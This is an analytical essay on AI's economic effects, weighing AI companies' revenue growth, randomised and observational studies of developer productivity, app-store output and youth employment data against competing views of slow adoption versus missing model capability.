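In April 2025 Patel asked Besiroglu and Erdil what would persuade them that AGI was closer than they thought. One of Besiroglu's answers was much higher revenue at OpenAI. He gave $100 billion perhaps a 40 per cent chance and said it would not greatly change his view, but that $500 billion would change it "quite a lot".

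Neither company had reached $100 billion on these figures, though Anthropic was close and the two together had probably passed it. By Besiroglu's standard, that should not change his view much. The higher threshold may also be close. The table starts from Anthropic's $80 billion at the end of October 2026.

| Growth in the run rate | When it reaches $500 billion |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | August 2027 |
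| Threefold a year | Mid-2028 |
| 2.3-fold a year, the latest pace | Early 2029 |

Growth usually slows as companies get larger, so even the date in the last row may be too early. But even if the company got there several years late, Besiroglu would have to revise his view well before 2040, the year he expects AI to be able to do all remote work.

Erdil gave less weight to revenue, however large. He said people pay trillions of dollars for oil, and this doesn't mean that oil is about to transform the world economy. Patel thought that if customers would pay $100 billion for a system, it must be helping them achieve something. Both points are fair, but oil is an odd example because it did help transform the economy over several decades, as Narayanan expects AI to do.

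In the 2025 Epoch AI episode, Sevilla said he thought AI companies could double their revenue every year until 2030, and that revenue of several hundred billion dollars a year would double the rate of economic growth. In the United States, doubling growth would mean about two extra percentage points, or about $640 billion of additional output every year. An AI industry whose revenue grew from $300 billion to $600 billion in a year would supply less than half of that, even if every dollar of revenue were new output. The rest would have to come from building chips and data centres, which Sevilla also mentions, or from customers who become more productive.

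### Four orders of magnitude

Patel compares AI revenue with the $50 trillion or more that people earn in wages each year. He has put AI revenue four orders of magnitude lower, a factor of 10,000, which implies about $5 billion.

| Revenue | Amount | Wages divided by revenue | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, booked in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 10,900 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic, run rate at the end of 2025 | $9 billion | 5,600 | 3.7 |
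| Anthropic, run rate in October 2026 | $80 billion | 625 | 2.8 |
| All AI spending, run rate in May 2026 | $150 billion | 333 | 2.5 |

A gap of four orders of magnitude between revenue and wages was therefore about right for one company's booked revenue in 2025, but too large for the industry as a whole. Sevilla said the industry was already making tens of billions of dollars that year, or about three orders of magnitude less than wages. The gap is now about two and a half orders of magnitude, and smaller still if one counts only knowledge workers' wages.

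Spending by Anthropic's customers rose to about nine times its starting level in ten months, which is hard to explain if slow adoption alone had kept it low. Customers can't have finished decades of reorganisation in that time. Better models and products are the likelier cause, as Patel would expect. But he used the size of the gap to argue that the models were far from AGI, and a gap that can shrink this quickly is a poor measure of that distance.

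Wages are also a strange target, because firms would expect AI to cost less than the people it replaces. AI's makers would earn $500 billion if it did all the work behind that $50 trillion at a hundredth of the price, or if it did 1 per cent of the work at full price. AI could therefore meet Besiroglu's higher threshold in an economy that has barely changed or in one that it runs almost entirely.

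### What revenue leaves out

Revenue figures exclude free use and understate growth in use when prices fall. If a company cuts its price by 90 per cent and customers use 20 times as much, its revenue only doubles. Revenue figures also exclude AI companies' use of their own models. The agents that do six times as much work as Anthropic's employees bring in no revenue directly, although they may be some of the most important in Kokotajlo's scenario.

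In other ways revenue overstates how much AI has changed, because firms pay for experiments that fail. Azhar spoke to about 30 finance businesses in New York. All planned to spend more on AI the next year, but none could point to an improvement of even a tenth of a percentage point from its spending so far. Just under 30 per cent of companies in the S&P 500 have told investors about a generative AI project with a measurable result, and Azhar admits that they are under pressure to report one.

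He thinks the finance firms are paying to learn, as factory owners did when they first installed electric motors. That is plausible, but firms that were only afraid of falling behind would spend the same way. Whether they renew their contracts will be better evidence. AI companies need them to stay. Azhar estimates that customers' current spending only roughly covers the depreciation on the past year's investment, and that revenue will have to double "again and again" to cover what the companies have committed to next.

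## What studies of output, productivity and jobs show

Revenue figures show what customers pay for AI, but not whether they produce more with it. In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was, if coding agents help as much as their users report. He also described a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20 per cent less productive.

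Amodei replied that the benefit at Anthropic was "really unambiguous", because a company under so much commercial pressure had no time to fool itself. But he estimated that coding models sped the company up by only 15 to 20 per cent overall, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

The study Patel referred to was a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 16 programmers to list real tasks in software projects they already worked on. A simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported how long they had spent on each. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude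 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The trial measured how long tasks took, although Patel told Amodei that the developers had merged less work. They took 19 per cent longer on each task, so they would finish about 16 per cent fewer tasks in the same hours. The confidence interval for the extra time was wide, from 2 to 39 per cent.

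The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average, so they already knew much of what a model would have to find out. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The result is now historical, since it covers tools from early 2025, and the developers' misjudgement matters more today than the result itself. They were wrong about their own work by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how many hours AI saves them.

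METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers in 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but it could no longer measure by how much, because many developers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

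This can hide a large effect. If AI saves no time on seven out of ten tasks and 90% of the time on the other three, but developers keep those three out of the trial, the trial will show no benefit.

Between February and April 2026, METR then surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed their work. They reported a median speed-up of three times, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. AI can raise speed more than value when people use it to quickly build things nobody needs, such as an unnecessary dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

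### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a package of proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

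Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target in the tenth month. To estimate AI's share of this, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and controlled for changes that affected everyone by using colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its old level at April 2026 rates of use. The rest of the doubling occurred among users and non-users alike, and may have come from AI in other ways, such as automated review, or from something else. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, though the researchers think these understate an effect that grows with use.

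The gain in pull requests apparently didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured whether the extra code was valuable.

The bottleneck moved to review, much as Narayanan would predict. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it coped by automating much of the reviewing.

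| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Edelman expected checking to become a formality once AI wrote better code than engineers, but at this company that was already happening before anyone had shown that the code was better. Reassuringly, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though that measure misses security holes and hard-to-maintain code. The company was also close to an ideal case, with enthusiastic managers and no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

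### Much more code and a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches users. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been equally active a year earlier. They then compared the two developers' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

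| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits (saved changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The headline figures, 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases, come from the last column, which adds up separate estimates. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed in 2022, so no single group of developers produced 180 per cent more commits. The increase in releases also varied widely by tool. It was 29 per cent for Claude Code users and close to zero for users of the interactive agents from GitHub and OpenAI.

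The results fit the bottleneck argument well. By Amdahl's law, making one part of a job 2.8 times faster speeds up the whole job by 1.3 times if that part was about 36 per cent of the work. That is close to Narayanan's independent guess that coding makes up about a third. The match is encouraging, but one pair of numbers can't confirm the law, since some share of the work would fit almost any pair.

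Demirer and colleagues made a more demanding test with the weak-link formula. They assumed that each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort, and looked for the elasticity of substitution that best fits the autocomplete results. It came out at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. With a weight of three quarters on the work from below, each stage follows

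gain at this stage = (0.75 × (gain below)^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

For 3.28 times as many lines of code, the formula gives 1.55 times as many files, then 1.30 times as many commits, then 1.09 times as many releases. The measured figures were 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10. Under the formula, even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, which exceeds that limit, probably because agents also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The bottleneck is real, but it moves as the tools improve, and a limit estimated from the tools of 2022 was already too low for those of 2025.

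The gap between commits and releases has other possible causes. A release takes time to prepare, and the effect was still growing when the measurements ended. A team that publishes every month may put twice as much into each release without publishing more often. Busy people may also be more likely to adopt new tools, which could explain some of the increase in commits. When the researchers applied their method to Docker, a popular tool without AI, they found a lasting rise of 23 per cent, which is large enough to matter but far below the effect of agents.

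### Apps that nobody uses

Data from app stores partly answer Patel's question about the renaissance of software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the stores for which Demirer and colleagues report it.

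They conclude that the new apps have brought consumers little benefit, partly because the share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. That goes slightly too far, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 per cent, the number that reaches ten ratings still rises by a third. Some of these additional apps may suit their users better than the apps they replaced.

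Narayanan expects a shift toward firms making their own software, but little of that shift would show up on GitHub or in the app stores. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million public GitHub files with a filename commonly used for coding-agent instructions, but cautions that public activity does not show how much usable software people produced. A useful program that a dentist's office writes to manage its own appointments adds nothing to these counts.

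### Productivity outside software

Evidence from other industries is thinner. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees. Two thirds used generative AI in early 2026, mostly in support functions. Of those users, 31 per cent, or about one in five of all firms surveyed, had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains over the next three years.

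National productivity figures are a poor way to detect effects of this size. If American workers turned every hour that AI saves them into output, the rise in saved hours that Bick, Blandin and Deming measured would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This is close to Cowen's half a point, but growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, so a single strong or weak year would not prove whether AI had begun to affect the economy.

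Economists had the same difficulty with computers before the boom of the 1990s, because a technology with delayed benefits looks the same as one that never delivers much until those benefits arrive.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data might show effects that don't appear in output figures. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

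They found no widespread loss of jobs. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment had grown by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent overall. For people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

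Fortune notes that critics disputed the first version as soon as it came out in August 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves list serious reasons for caution, including that the gap shrinks when they allow for education and that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. They have also changed their headline measure from a 13 per cent decline, adjusted for changes at each firm, to a simple comparison, which gives 19 per cent. The adjusted estimates still show a decline, but they now depend more on modelling choices.

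The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. According to the Stanford team's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the discrepancy between the two sources is concentrated in education, healthcare and public administration. Cowen expects AI to spread slowly in these sectors, so the national effect may well be smaller than 19 per cent.

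In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found no comparable split by exposure to AI. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment in Canada generally grew whether or not AI could do much of the work. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the end of the pandemic, population changes or the trade dispute with the United States.

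The research centre CSLS (2026) found that youth unemployment in Canada had risen mostly among teenagers, to over 20 per cent by mid-2026, and that weak hiring explained 89 per cent of the rise. Few teenagers do the office work that AI is best at, so weak hiring of young people is not in itself a sign that AI is affecting jobs. The Stanford comparison between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI is the better test.

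The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers in those occupations leave or lose jobs at about the same rate as others. But it measures the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Firms in the Banque de France survey expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

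If AI is behind the American gap, hiring has responded faster than most forms of adoption. This would make sense, because a firm can leave a vacancy empty without reorganising anything. Managers may also leave vacancies empty because they expect AI to take over the work, in which case the jobs would disappear before AI could do them.

### Engineers and radiologists

Narayanan uses employment figures to argue that AI amplifies workers instead of replacing them. In his Seoul keynote, he said the data completely contradict the idea that if engineers become ten times as productive, only a tenth as many will be needed. He and Kapoor had looked at companies that blamed AI for layoffs and found that every one was under financial pressure, which made AI a convenient excuse (AI as Normal Technology).

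The payroll data support him on total employment, since even the most exposed occupations have grown. But the Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that in customer service and another exposed occupation, employment fell among the youngest workers while it held steady or grew among older ones.

The forecast Narayanan rejects also depends on whether one counts commits or releases. If developers write 2.8 times as many commits, a firm could produce its old number of commits with 64 per cent fewer developers. But if they publish only 1.3 times as many releases, it could cut just 23 per cent of them without publishing less often, and it would need all of them if customers wanted 30 per cent more releases.

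His other main example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than radiologists could. Narayanan says the number of radiologists has grown since then, that they have adopted AI enthusiastically, and that doctors order more scans when scans are cheaper.

This is a good argument against predicting unemployment from one capability, but it doesn't support slow adoption in particular. Radiologists also examine patients, perform procedures and advise other doctors, so Patel could say the software never did the whole job. Hospitals and insurers generally want a doctor to sign the report, so the delay could equally come from the software not being allowed to work alone. And since radiologists train for many years, today's headcount partly reflects decisions hospitals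 and students made before ChatGPT was released.

### Telling slow adoption from missing capability

Like the evidence from radiology, most of the evidence fits both Patel's and Narayanan's explanations. Patel expects small effects because today's models cannot do whole jobs, while Narayanan expects them because firms have not reorganised. In the Banque de France survey, 38 per cent of firms named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using AI more. That figure is consistent with either view, since a firm may lack a use because the model can't do what it needs or because nobody there has worked out what to use it for.

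Tracking the same users when a new model comes out can help separate the two explanations. Their output should jump with the new model if capability is the constraint, but climb steadily as they learn if adoption is. Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply with Opus 4.5. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change for months, showed no such rise. This is a small version of the experiment Mowshowitz imagined, in which AI companies stop releasing better models, and the result favours Patel. But it covers individual programmers for about 30 weeks, which is far too short to observe a firm reorganising.

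By contrast, data from the company that He and colleagues studied seem to support Narayanan, though less strongly than they first appear to. Developers gained more as they used AI more, and the gap between AI users and non-users did not widen after any of three model releases. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the comparison is imprecise. The average gain also barely grew with time, from 1.32 times after three months to 1.41 times after nine. Heavy users gained far more than light users, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

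New organisations provide another comparison, because they have no old procedures to change. At the same company, AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. However, new repositories are not equivalent to new firms, and newer code is also smaller, more modern and easier for a model to understand. In METR's second trial, by contrast, the newcomers, whose projects included less mature ones, gained less than the returning developers.

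New projects have adopted agents quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19 per cent of GitHub projects showed traces of them in October 2025, and *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes them as already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects. It would be more informative to know whether start-ups that organise around agents outgrow established competitors with access to the same models. Young firms usually grow faster anyway, so a fair test would compare these start-ups with start-ups of the same age from before 2022. If they grow no faster than the earlier start-ups did, old procedures are probably not what holds the established firms back.

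Independent app makers face few obstacles to adopting AI, since they need no committee's approval and have no departments to reorganise. They have produced many more apps without attracting more use. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them. Data on how long people keep the new apps they install could settle this. If people keep using them as long as users kept earlier apps, the problem is discovery, which is a kind of adoption lag. If they soon delete them, the app makers and their AI agents are not yet making software that people want.

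The most direct test would give agents complete freelance jobs, with the client's original brief and files, and ask clients whether they would pay for the work without telling them who did it. Freelancers work from outside the firm, so a client would have little to reorganise to use an agent instead. Patel would be largely right about today's models if agents failed most of these jobs, and wrong if they passed but clients still hired people at many times the price. Success would show less about permanent jobs, because clients write freelance briefs for people who don't know the firm, and employees rarely get such a brief.
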